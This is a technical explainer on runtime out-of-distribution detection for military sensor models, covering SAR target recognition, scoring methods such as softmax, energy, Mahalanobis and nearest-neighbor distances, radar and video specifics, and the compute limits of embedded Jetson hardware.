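# Runtime out-of-distribution detection on military platforms

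## Why a fielded model needs a check on each input

Runtime out-of-distribution detection is a software check that runs alongside a machine-learning model in use. It scores how much each input differs from the training data and flags any that score too high. On a military platform, the input may be a radar image from a drone, a sonar return on a ship or a camera frame on a ground vehicle. The check exists because a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into named classes, returns an answer even when it has no basis for one.

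Much of the military research concerns automatic target recognition (ATR), especially on images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR). ATR software detects and classifies possible targets in sensor data. A SAR sensor builds an image from the echoes it collects as an aircraft or satellite carries it along. It works at night and through cloud, but its images are noisy. Lee and Kim (2024) point out in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* that different targets can look very similar in these images.

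### The eleventh vehicle

A SAR classifier trained on the standard public dataset, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), can distinguish ten types of vehicle: two tanks, two armored personnel carriers, an infantry fighting vehicle, a scout car, a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. For each image, the network computes a raw score for each type. A last step called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of all ten. The ten probabilities always add up to one, and none is assigned to "something else".

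Now suppose a missile launcher that is not in the training data drives into view, and the network gives it a raw score of 6 for the truck and 1 for each of the other nine vehicles. Softmax returns e⁶ / (e⁶ + 9e¹), or about 94% for the truck. If the launcher were a worse match for everything, all ten raw scores might be four points lower, at 2 for the truck and −3 for the rest. Softmax would still return about 94%, because it depends only on the differences between the scores. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, describe this as a structural problem, since confidence measures which known class fits best but not whether any of them fits.

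A better network does not necessarily fix this problem. Chen and colleagues tested two networks on ordinary photographs of aircraft, with 50 variants used in training and 50 held back. Replacing an older image network (ResNet50) with a newer one (DINOv2) raised the share of familiar aircraft that the system accepted and labelled correctly from 10% to 50%, but it made the confident mistakes worse. Among the unfamiliar aircraft that received at least 90% confidence, a simple confidence cutoff wrongly accepted 48% with the older network and 87% with the newer one.

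Radar results are less consistent. Lee and Kim trained a network on five of the MSTAR vehicles and tested it on all ten. The network's top probability separated trained from untrained vehicles fairly well. When they trained on the other five instead, the separation was much worse. Someone who had run only the first experiment would have concluded that low confidence was a good enough way to detect untrained vehicles.

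Another remedy is to add a class for "other". Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) did something close to this in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, a paper partly from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They trained models on ten "mission targets" and three further vehicles to be rejected, then tested them on vehicles absent from training. Even an average of 25 models labelled many of the unseen vehicles as one of two particular mission targets. Engineers can only teach rejection with the vehicles they have, and a platform in the field may meet others. *Extended Openmax approach for the classification of radar images with a rejection option* addresses a harder task that is closer to the platform's position, adding a reject option to a network for the ten MSTAR vehicles with no prior knowledge of the unknowns.

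### Semantic shift, covariate shift and drift

An input is in-distribution, or familiar, if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar, if it does not. An input can be unfamiliar in two ways.

The missile launcher is a case of semantic shift, because it belongs to a class that was not in the model's training data. In covariate shift, the class is known, but weather, viewing angle or a different sensor has changed its appearance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) formally defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from US Navy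 and Air Force laboratories, provides a military example. Its models were trained on simulated radar images of ten vehicles at elevation angles of roughly 14 to 17 degrees, and one test set shows two of the same vehicles from 30 degrees. Radar shadows are shorter at the higher angle, so the same vehicle produces a different pattern.

Covariate shift can make a classifier fail even when the inputs contain no new classes. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) trained models to distinguish cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels in images from one satellite, with a resolution of about 20 meters, and tested them on the same three ship types in much sharper images from another. One model scored 64.5% accuracy by labeling nearly every ship as cargo, because cargo ships made up 64.5% of the test set.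 It recognized 99.8% of the cargo ships and none of the tankers or fishing vessels. Its balanced accuracy, the average over the three types, was 33.3%, the same as a model would get by answering "cargo" every time.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should react to covariate shift. Rainey and colleagues cite an argument by Ahmed and Courville that only new classes matter in practice, since a good classifier should cope with a changed appearance. They reply that researchers are still working on how to build such classifiers, which suggests that none exist yet. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats new classes and changed appearance as independent axes. It sees a use for one detector when a system meets a new category, and for another when the system operates at night and its accuracy on familiar categories may fall. Both shifts can occur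 together, as when a system meets an unknown vehicle at night.

The right response to an out-of-distribution input can depend on the type of shift. Hodge and colleagues note that an autonomous vehicle may need to treat a blurred road sign differently from a sign it has never seen. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that even within one type of shift, the right remedy may be to clean up the input, discard it or retrain the model.

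The terminology varies. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2021 survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, groups OOD detection with anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and outlier detection as closely related problems. Radar engineers often call rejecting unknown vehicles "confuser rejection".

Drift is a lasting change, unlike a single odd image. If an army welds anti-drone cages onto its tanks, the inputs drift, and after some months most images of those tanks will show cages. The correct answers can also drift, because once the enemy has captured enough vehicles of a friendly type, the same image no longer shows that the vehicle is friendly. Inspecting a single image can't reveal that change. Detecting drift takes statistics over many inputs, often from a whole fleet.

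### What testing and operating limits leave open

The usual way to evaluate a classifier is to hold back part of the collected data and score the model on it. Rainey and colleagues explain that this held-back data is statistically identical to the training data, so a good score establishes only a baseline, and that nobody can collect in advance the data the model will meet in the field. Their main set of real radar images holds 1,345 pictures of ten vehicles, all within a four-degree band of elevation and at headings between 10 and 80 degrees, which leaves out most headings.

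Filling the gaps is expensive. Ten vehicles at 72 headings and nine elevations, on five kinds of ground and with four fits of external equipment, make 129,600 combinations, and that leaves out every other vehicle. In *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the US defense research and engineering office, USD(R&E), writes that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational and live-fire testing of such systems. This testing remains necessary, and it shows how a model performs across the conditions that the testers sampled. A runtime check addresses the narrower question of whether the model's current image resembles its training data.

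A platform may also check whether it is within its operating limits, which is easy to confuse with checking its inputs. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions for which engineers have designed and assured it. For a drone, this might be a particular stretch of coast, in daylight, below a certain altitude and wind speed. An operating-limits check compares the position, clock, altimeter and weather readings with these conditions, but does not examine the content of the image.

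A drone can encounter an unfamiliar missile launcher on a clear morning, well inside its approved area. The limits check passes, and only an input check might catch the problem. A drone can also stray outside its approved area into a valley full of familiar trucks, where every image looks normal and only the limits check will detect the problem.

Hodge and colleagues divide possible inputs into regions, using a European road-sign reader as their example. A Chinese sign lies outside the system's operating domain, while a rare European sign lies inside it but barely features in the training data. They also describe a harder case, a sign that was in the training data but that the model failed to learn because of how its developers tuned the training. Such an input can look familiar and still get the wrong label, so an input check may well miss it.

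### From input to log

On a platform with an input check, the launcher's image goes to both the classifier and the detector. The detector computes a novelty score from 1 to 5, which is higher for less familiar inputs. Before the mission, engineers set a threshold of 3 using a calibration set of familiar examples kept out of training. If the launcher's image scores 4, the detector flags it. The flag triggers a response, and the platform logs the event.

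There are three basic responses, and a platform can combine them:

- Abstain: the model withholds its output, and the launcher appears on the display as an unidentified vehicle.
- Alert an operator: a person sees the image and the flag, and decides what the object is or what to do about it.
- Switch to a fallback mode: the platform changes to a simpler, better-verified behavior such as stopping, loitering or flying home. Runtime assurance is the branch of engineering that designs such switches.

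The right response to an unfamiliar input depends on what the model's output is for. Leaving one vehicle unidentified in a reconnaissance drone's footage usually does little harm. When a model is steering, withholding its output is not enough, because something still has to control the vehicle. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a test in which software on a small taxiing aircraft detected that the camera feed was noisy or obscured and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue.

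The log should hold the input, the score, the threshold in use and the response. Hodge and colleagues list data and model updates among the actions a detection may trigger, and those updates need the stored inputs. Unflagged inputs, or at least a sample of them, are worth logging too, because nobody can look for missed detections later without them.

### Measuring a detector

In this invented example, engineers test the detector on 100 familiar and 20 unfamiliar images. The detector gives each image a novelty score from 1 to 5 and flags every image that scores above the threshold.

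| Novelty score | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | False alarm rate if the threshold is this score | Detection rate if the threshold is this score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 25 | 2 | 25% | 85% |
| 3 | 20 | 2 | 5% | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1% | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0% |

The detection rate is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector flags. With the threshold at 3, it flags 15 of the 20 unfamiliar images, those that score 4 or 5, for a rate of 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of familiar images that it flags, which is 5 of 100 at this threshold. Lowering the threshold to 1 catches 19 of the 20 unfamiliar images but also flags half of the familiar ones. With only 20 unfamiliar images, each one moves the detection rate by five points, so rates from small tests are somewhat unreliable.

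AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, describes the detector across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. The table contains 20 × 100 = 2,000 pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar image. The unfamiliar image scores higher in 1,715 of them and ties in 170. Counting each tie as half gives 1,800 out of 2,000, an AUROC of 0.90. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Real values vary widely. When Awais and colleagues held tankers out of training, the best result for one distance-based score was 0.88 on the sharper satellite images and 0.48 on the coarser ones.

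FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%. Papers differ on which class counts as "positive". Flynn and colleagues define a true positive as an unfamiliar vehicle that the detector flags. Under that definition, the detector in the table reaches a 95% true-positive rate with the threshold at 1, where it also flags 50 of the 100 familiar images, so FPR95 is 50%. If the familiar class is positive instead, a true positive is a familiar image that the detector lets through. With the threshold at 3, it lets through 95 of the 100 familiar images and 5 of the 20 unfamiliar ones, so FPR95 is 25%.

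The detector, the images and the AUROC of 0.90 are the same in both cases. Hodge and colleagues advise developers to write requirements as a false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate, rather than asking for a "robust" detector. This advice is sound if the requirement also names the positive class. Otherwise, a supplier could deliver a detector with an FPR95 of 25% that the buyer's testers would measure at 50%.

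## How a detector scores an input as unfamiliar

The main methods compute a novelty score from a classifier's features, from its logits, or with a separate model. Features are numbers that the classifier computes from an image to describe the shapes and textures that help tell the trained classes apart. The classifier's last layer combines the features into logits, the raw scores that go into softmax.

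Most of the basic scores date from 2016 to 2022, and researchers still use them. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares its new method with softmax, energy, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor scores. Many papers assign higher scores to familiar inputs, so anyone comparing formulas has to check the sign.

### Scores from the logits

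The simplest novelty score is one minus the highest softmax probability. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016. It needs only the probabilities that the classifier already outputs, so a buyer could add it even if the supplier keeps the network's internals secret. Its weakness, as in the missile launcher example, is that softmax preserves only the differences between logits and loses their overall level.

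The energy score, from 2020, keeps the level. For logits f₁, f₂ and so on, it is

E = −T log Σ exp(fᵢ / T)

where log is the natural logarithm and T, the temperature, is a constant, usually 1. It needs the logits themselves, because the probabilities no longer contain the level. Two inputs to a three-class network show the difference:

| Logits | Sum of exponentials | Top softmax probability | Energy (T = 1) |
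|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 6, 5 | 2,981.0 + 403.4 + 148.4 = 3,532.8 | 2,981.0 / 3,532.8 = 0.84 | −log 3,532.8 = −8.17 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 20.1 + 2.7 + 1.0 = 23.8 | 20.1 / 23.8 = 0.84 | −log 23.8 = −3.17 |

The missile launcher's two sets of raw scores both gave the truck 94% confidence under softmax, but their energies are −6.06 and −2.06. Each logit in the second set is lower by the same amount, which raises the energy by exactly that amount. Because its energy is higher, the second input counts as less familiar.

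The energy score works if familiar inputs produce larger logits than unfamiliar ones. They often do, but ordinary training doesn't enforce it. Training rewards the right probabilities, which stay the same when every logit rises or falls by the same amount.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a broader objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, arguing that a score based on logits measures whether the network is unsure which known label fits, rather than whether the input is unfamiliar. A photograph showing objects from several trained classes is familiar, yet it makes the network unsure. Logit-based scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The network was also as sure of pictures of striped textures, which belonged to no trained class, as it was of familiar images. On a military platform, a detector using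 these scores could wrongly flag a tank parked beside a truck as unfamiliar, or fail to flag an unknown launcher on a truck chassis.

These scores have uses besides rejection. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) uses energy, softmax and several other scores to search for the transformed version of an input that scores as most familiar. This might make an image of an object at an odd angle usable, where a plain detector would only flag it.

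### Distances between features

The Mahalanobis score, from 2018, measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes. Engineers pass the training images through the network and record the features φ(x) of each image x. They compute the mean μ_c for each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together, which records how much the features vary around their class means and which of them vary together. The novelty score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, in units of that variation:

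s(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Suppose a detector uses two uncorrelated features, and the truck class has its mean at (0, 0), with a variance of 4 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second. An input at (2, 0) scores 2²/4 = 1. An input at (0, 2) is the same straight-line distance from the mean but scores 2²/0.25 = 16, because trucks vary much less in the second feature.

The method needs access to the features and one pass over the training data, but no retraining. It also assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that many networks violate these assumptions badly. The length of the feature vector, meaning its distance from zero, varied much more than the bell-shaped model predicts. In one network, SwinV2, images with short feature vectors got low novelty scores whether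 or not they were familiar. Plain or nearly uniform images often produce short vectors, so the detector could miss inputs that a person would reject at a glance. A camera with a covered lens would produce similar images.

The remedy is to divide every feature vector by its own length before computing the means, the covariance and the score. The vectors (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only direction affects the score. The normalized score outperformed the plain score on 41 of 44 networks. With SwinV2, the plain score failed on 10 of 17 artificial test patterns, such as noise and single colors, while the normalized score failed on none. Two of the three networks that did not benefit were trained with a recipe that already produces feature lengths close to what the bell-shaped model predicts.

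The nearest-neighbor score, from 2022, makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. Rainey and colleagues applied it to radar images. They passed a reference set through the network, scaled each feature vector to length one and stored the scaled vectors. The novelty score of a new image is the distance from its scaled vector to the k-th nearest stored vector, where the engineer chooses k.

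Here is a case small enough to work by hand. Four training images have the scaled features P₁ = (1, 0), P₂ = (0.8, 0.6), P₃ = (0.6, 0.8) and P₄ = (0, 1). A truck arrives with features (4.8, 1.4), and then a launcher with (−3, 4). Both vectors have length 5, so they scale to (0.96, 0.28) and (−0.6, 0.8). The truck's distance to P₁ is √((0.96 − 1)² + (0.28 − 0)²) = √0.08 = 0.28, and the other distances follow in the same way:

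| New image | To P₁ | To P₂ | To P₃ | To P₄ | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 1.20 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Launcher | 1.79 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.20 |

With k = 1, a single odd training image near the launcher would make the launcher look familiar. A larger k protects against this, but it also raises the scores of familiar vehicles that appear in only a few training images. In Rainey and colleagues' tests, k values of 1, 10 and 100 mostly gave similar results.

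A distance-based score cannot separate inputs that the network maps to the same features. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required features that separate cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Even when useful features exist, they may be a small part of the total. In tests on larger networks, keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the directions that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

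This may be partly why no score is best in every case. One table in *CORE* (2026) shows an average error rate of 97.7% for the nearest-neighbor score and 60.7% for energy, but across Müller and Hein's 44 networks, nearest neighbors did slightly better than energy. An engineer therefore has to test the candidate scores on the network the platform will carry. Combining a feature score with a logit score is a common idea, but Li and colleagues found that it helped only on some networks and datasets.

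### Models of what familiar data look like

Another approach is to train a separate model, an autoencoder, on familiar inputs without class labels. Its encoder compresses an input into a short code, and its decoder rebuilds the input from that code. After training, it should rebuild familiar inputs well and others badly, so the novelty score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², where x is the input and x̂ is the rebuilt input. This works alongside any classifier or without one. However, a flexible autoencoder can also learn to rebuild unfamiliar inputs well, which keeps their scores low.

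Other generative models, such as normalizing flows, estimate p(x), the probability density of an input under the familiar data. A detector can use −log p(x) as the novelty score, but Li and colleagues show why this is not the right quantity. Suppose familiar readings follow a bell curve centered on 0, and unfamiliar readings follow one of the same width centered on 2. A familiar reading of −1.8 has a lower density under the familiar curve than an unfamiliar reading of 1.2, so the detector would flag the familiar one first. The best detector here flags high readings, but choosing it requires already knowing where the unfamiliar data lie.

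Density also depends on the units used for pixel values. Rainey and colleagues express the brightness of radar pixels as the fourth root of power before training. A conversion like this can change which of two vehicle images has the higher density, though neither vehicle has become more or less familiar. A better density model doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues tested normalizing flows of several sizes on photographs of faces, and those that fitted the faces better were not consistently better at detecting other photographs.

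### Ensembles and outlier exposure

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately for the same task. The amount by which their predictions for an input differ can serve as the novelty score. The usual formula is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely.

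If two networks both return 50% for tank and 50% for truck, their average prediction has an entropy of 0.69, and so does each individual prediction. The score is the difference between these entropies, so it is zero when the networks agree, even if both predictions are uncertain. If one network returns 100% tank and the other 100% truck, the average prediction still has an entropy of 0.69, but each individual prediction has zero, so the score is 0.69. A single network's softmax probability can't distinguish an input that is hard to classify from one on which networks disagree.

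An ensemble can miss an unfamiliar input when its networks all make the same mistake. Networks trained on the same ten vehicles, for example, may all label a launcher as a truck. Li and colleagues point out that more training data makes this worse, because the networks converge on the same solution and stop disagreeing about any input. They tested this with an approximate method that treats the last layer's weights as uncertain, and found that as familiar data increased, detection worsened towards the level of a single ordinary network. An ensemble also multiplies the training work, and the platform has to run every network.

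Outlier exposure changes the training itself. Alongside the familiar data, engineers collect a set of outliers, which are inputs that belong to none of the classes, and train the network to be maximally unsure about them. The quantity that training minimizes is

L = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over familiar inputs + α × average of ℓ(f(x′), u) over outliers

Here f(x) is the logits and y is the correct label. The cross-entropy ℓ is a penalty that grows as the predicted probabilities move away from the target, and α sets how much the outliers count. For outliers, the target u gives every class the same probability, which is 10% for each of the ten MSTAR vehicles. After training, the detector scores inputs with an ordinary softmax or energy score.

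How well training with outliers works depends on the outliers chosen. Li and colleagues trained a network on ten classes of small photographs, using a separate collection of photographs as outliers. Detection improved on most of the datasets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. Accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance fell by more than 10%. On a military platform, that would mean better rejection of new vehicle types but more mistakes on known vehicles in snow or dust.

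Adding an "other" class has a similar limit. In another of their experiments, the familiar classes were keyboards and porcupines, and cups and skyscrapers served as examples of "other". The network then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This fits the radar result, in which a network trained to reject three vehicles still mistook many unseen vehicles for mission targets.

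### Scores from foundation models

Large pretrained networks, often called foundation models, can supply better features for the older scores. Müller and Hein got their lowest average error by applying the normalized Mahalanobis score to a large pretrained network. In Li and colleagues' hardest test, however, even a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data gave some familiar and unfamiliar images indistinguishable features, which left an error of more than 5% that no feature-based score could remove.

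The second way is to compare images with words. CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions, turns an image and a phrase into vectors of length one that point in similar directions when the two match. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes the match between image x and label y as

h(x, y) = κ · f_X(x)ᵀ f_T(Δ(y))

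where f_X and f_T are the image and text encoders, Δ(y) puts the label into a short phrase, and κ is a scaling constant. No training on the familiar images is necessary, only a list of their class names.

NegLabel detects unfamiliar images by adding thousands of negative labels, which are names of things outside the familiar classes. It applies a softmax to the image's similarities to all the labels, and the novelty score is the share that falls on the negative ones. Suppose the familiar labels are "tank" and "truck", the only negative label is "crane", and the similarities are multiplied by a scaling factor κ of 100. If the image's similarities to these labels are 0.24, 0.28 and 0.31 before scaling, the novelty score is e³¹ / (e²⁴ + e²⁸ + e³¹), or about 95%. *Respecting Modality Gap* uses 10,000 labels, each in a phrase of the form "The nice truck". NegLabel also splits its negative labels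 into random groups, scores the image against each group and averages the results.

*NegAS* (2026), which applies negative labels to object detection, uses a language model to generate candidates and keeps those least similar to the familiar class names. It discards labels too close to those names, such as "school bus" and "sofa", which prevents familiar objects from matching a negative label. This filtering probably also weakens the detector where a military user needs it most, since it might discard a name like "missile launcher truck". CLIP learned from ordinary captioned pictures, so its matching of words to images may not carry over to radar or sonar.

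### What changes with radar

Radar images contain speckle, a grainy noise, and clutter, the echoes from ground, vegetation or waves. Both affect the features, so a new field may change a distance score as much as a new vehicle does. Lee and Kim try to cancel the clutter by subtracting one feature vector from another, using pairs from the same class and from different classes, and giving the detector the differences instead of the vectors. If two vehicles stood in similar surroundings, the surroundings' contribution to the features should largely disappear. Thermal noise does not cancel, because it is random in each image. The method also depends on similar scenes, so it may help least when a platform moves to new terrain.

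A second difference is that raw radar data consist of complex numbers. The size of each number gives the strength of the echo, and its angle, called the phase, gives the echo's position in the wave's cycle. When an object moves toward or away from the radar, the phase shifts from pulse to pulse, which reveals the object's speed. A detector that uses only strength loses this information. If the true sample is 1 and an autoencoder rebuilds it as −1, the strengths match, but the squared error between the complex numbers is |1 − (−1)|² = 4.

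Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, built an autoencoder that works with complex numbers throughout. It is a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder outputs a small probability distribution over codes where a plain one outputs a single code. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps these distributions close to a standard bell curve. The training data contain only sea clutter and receiver noise, with no targets. At each distance from the radar, the full method then does the following:

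1. It takes a short run of successive echoes, 16 in the simulations.
2. It estimates the clutter's strength and correlations from neighboring distances and rescales the echoes so that typical clutter has equal strength everywhere and no correlation. Engineers call this whitening, and the Mahalanobis score does the same to features through Σ⁻¹.
3. It applies a Fourier transform, which sorts the echoes by speed.
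4. It passes the result z through the autoencoder to get ẑ, and computes the score Σ|zₙ − ẑₙ|².
5. It compares the score with a threshold from separate target-free data, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

The autoencoder was trained only on the sea, so any boat counts as "out-of-distribution", an unusual use of the term that includes types the navy's classifier reliably recognizes. The method detects objects in clutter but can't be used to determine whether a ship's class is new.

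On simulated clutter with occasional strong spikes, the autoencoder found weaker targets than a standard adaptive detector could. On real recordings from the South African coast, the autoencoder without whitening was clearly weaker than the best standard detector for targets with little or no speed toward the radar, although the paper's abstract reports gains both with and without whitening. Whitening improved the autoencoder, and a weighted combination of the two detectors did best. At the same detection rate, the combination could find targets roughly 0.5 to 2 decibels weaker than the standard detector alone, a useful but modest gain. Whitening relies on the neighboring distances containing only sea, so a group of boats close together could spoil the estimate.

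### What changes with video

Successive video frames are nearly identical, so several flagged frames in a row are weaker evidence than the same number of independent flags. If frames were independent, a detector that flags 5% of familiar frames would falsely flag three in a row about once in 8,000 tries (0.05³). But glare on a lens that causes one false flag will usually still be there in the next frame, so the true chance could be close to 5%. Averaging the scores over a second of video reduces the effect of flicker and random noise, but does little about a cause that lasts the whole second.

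Correlation between video frames can also distort nearest-neighbor scores during calibration. If engineers randomly split one video into training and calibration frames, nearly every calibration frame will closely resemble a training frame, so its distance will be tiny. They would then set the threshold too low, and ordinary frames from the next flight would score above it. Splitting the data by flight or by day avoids this.

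### Objects that never get a box

On many platforms, the model is an object detector, which draws a box around each object in a scene and labels it. Each box then gets its own novelty score. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) shows that small boxes and boxes cut off by the image border give unusual features even when the object is familiar. When one threshold for all boxes was set for a 5% false alarm rate, the actual rate on everyday photographs ranged from almost zero to 20%, depending on the box's size and whether the box touched the image border. Vehicles look smaller from a higher altitude, so a drone could face the same problem whenever it climbs.

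PLUM computes a normalized Mahalanobis score from the features inside an object's bounding box, then ranks it only against familiar boxes that are similar in size and touch the image border in the same way. In one photograph, the object detector labeled a giraffe as a horse with 96% confidence, and PLUM ranked it among the most unusual 0.2% of comparable boxes. PLUM did not flag a zebra that looked much like a horse.

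The choice of layer also made a large difference. Features from the end of the general image-processing part of the network gave an AUROC of 93.0 out of 100, while features from the last layer before the class scores gave 65.0. This supports Li and colleagues' argument that layers trained only to separate known classes lose information that distinguishes unknown objects. However, some of the success may come from differences between the image collections rather than the objects. In one test pairing, PLUM partly separated the two collections even on boxes that contained no object, with an AUROC of 73.5.

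These novelty scores can be computed only for objects that the object detector has drawn a box around. Training teaches it to ignore everything outside its classes, and a launcher without a box gets no score. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in the standard benchmark. An object detector trained on driving scenes produced no box above the confidence threshold for 59% of the images in one unfamiliar set. The usual AUROC and FPR95 figures leave out such images, so a novelty detector can score well on these metrics while the system ignores most unknown objects. Objects that resembled a trained class got boxes more often than very different ones, but the system also mistook them for familiar objects more often.

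Training with outliers doesn't directly address an object detector's failure to draw boxes around unknown objects. VOS, a well-known method, creates artificial outliers during training so that the detector rejects wrong boxes. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that VOS was not meant to draw boxes around unknown objects, although it produced 25% more such boxes in one test.

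Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, followed 15,704 unknown objects in everyday photographs through an object detector with an added "not known" output to find where the objects were lost. For 61% of them, the detector drew a good box and labeled it unknown, then discarded it. This happened because the detector keeps only the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image, and patches of empty background scored higher on "not known" than real objects did. Only about 0.5% of the unknown objects survived this last step.

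NEST adds a small component that predicts how well each box fits an object, whatever the object is. The component learns from the known classes to estimate how much a box overlaps the object's true box, as a share of the total area the two boxes cover. When the system kept the 100 boxes with the best predicted fit, it found 43.5% of the unknown objects. NEST can also assign an unknown object to a broader group, such as "vehicle" or "animal", which would give an operator more information than "unknown".

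More than half of the unknown objects still went unreported, and the test images were everyday photographs, not military ones. A platform could also compute a novelty score for the whole frame, which doesn't require a bounding box. But a launcher that fills 1% of the frame may barely change that score.

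## Running the check within a platform's power, memory and time limits

The detector shares a processor, a battery and a deadline with the model it monitors. Most published measurements on small hardware come from NVIDIA's Jetson modules, commercial computers for robots, drones and vehicles. NVIDIA recommends the Orin NX module for drones. NVIDIA's *Jetson Orin NX System-on-Module* (2021) gives its size as 69.6 by 45 millimeters, smaller than a credit card.

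| Module | Memory | Power settings |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 4 GB | 5–10 W |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 8 GB | 7–25 W |
| Jetson Orin NX | 8 or 16 GB | 10–40 W |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 64 GB | 15–60 W |
| Jetson Thor | 128 GB | 40–130 W |

The power figures for the Orin modules come from NVIDIA's specifications and cover everything that runs on the module. A lower power setting does not always save energy. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), which measured a system for sizing cucumbers, found that a Jetson used 73% more energy per cucumber at its 7 W setting than at 15 W. This is probably because the slower processor kept the rest of the board running for longer.

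### A deadline of 33 milliseconds

At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. The object detector and the novelty detector together have to keep up with that rate.

On some modules, the object detector alone is too slow. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) describes an object detector for drone images that takes 41 ms per frame on an Orin Nano, so it misses the 33 ms deadline even without a novelty check. On the larger AGX Orin it takes about 15 ms, which leaves 18 ms for the check. Engineers limited to the Nano could use a faster object detector, YOLOv5n, which takes about 24 ms and leaves 9 ms. YOLOv5n is less accurate, however, so making time for the novelty check this way would make object detection worse.

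At 30 frames a second and 20 objects per frame, the novelty detector has to compute 600 scores a second. A method that needs 5 ms per object would take 100 ms per frame if it handled the objects one at a time. One solution is to check only every third or fourth frame, which loses little when successive frames are nearly identical.

A check that keeps up with the camera can still take longer than 33 ms to react to an event, because frames take time to reach the processor. In flight tests for *FlyPose* (2026), frames arrived about 300 ms after the events they showed. A drone flying at 15 meters per second covers 4.5 meters in that time.

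### What each score costs

Consider a classifier that sorts images into ten classes using 512 features. ResNet-18, a small image network with that many features, needs about 1.8 billion multiply-adds per image. The scores add very different amounts to this:

| Score | Extra arithmetic per input | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax or energy | Ten exponentials and a sum | Almost none |
| Mahalanobis | About 0.27 million multiply-adds | About 1 MB |
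| Nearest neighbor, 50,000 stored vectors | 25.6 million multiply-adds | 102 MB |
| Autoencoder | One pass through a second network | The second network |
| Ensemble of five | Four more passes through the classifier | Four more classifiers |

The softmax and energy scores take almost no extra computation because the classifier has already computed the logits. For the Mahalanobis score, the processor multiplies the features by a 512 × 512 matrix once (262,144 multiply-adds), then compares the result with ten class means (5,120 more). For the nearest-neighbor score, it compares the 512 features with each of 50,000 stored vectors. At four bytes per number, those vectors occupy 102 MB.

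Nearest-neighbor scoring needs little arithmetic, but it may require moving a lot of data. The distributor Macnica lists the Orin NX's memory speed as 102.4 GB per second, so reading the whole list takes at least 1 ms. Reading it separately for each of 20 objects takes at least 20 of the 33 ms available. Scoring all 20 objects in one pass requires only one read per frame, which cuts the reading time to about 1 ms.

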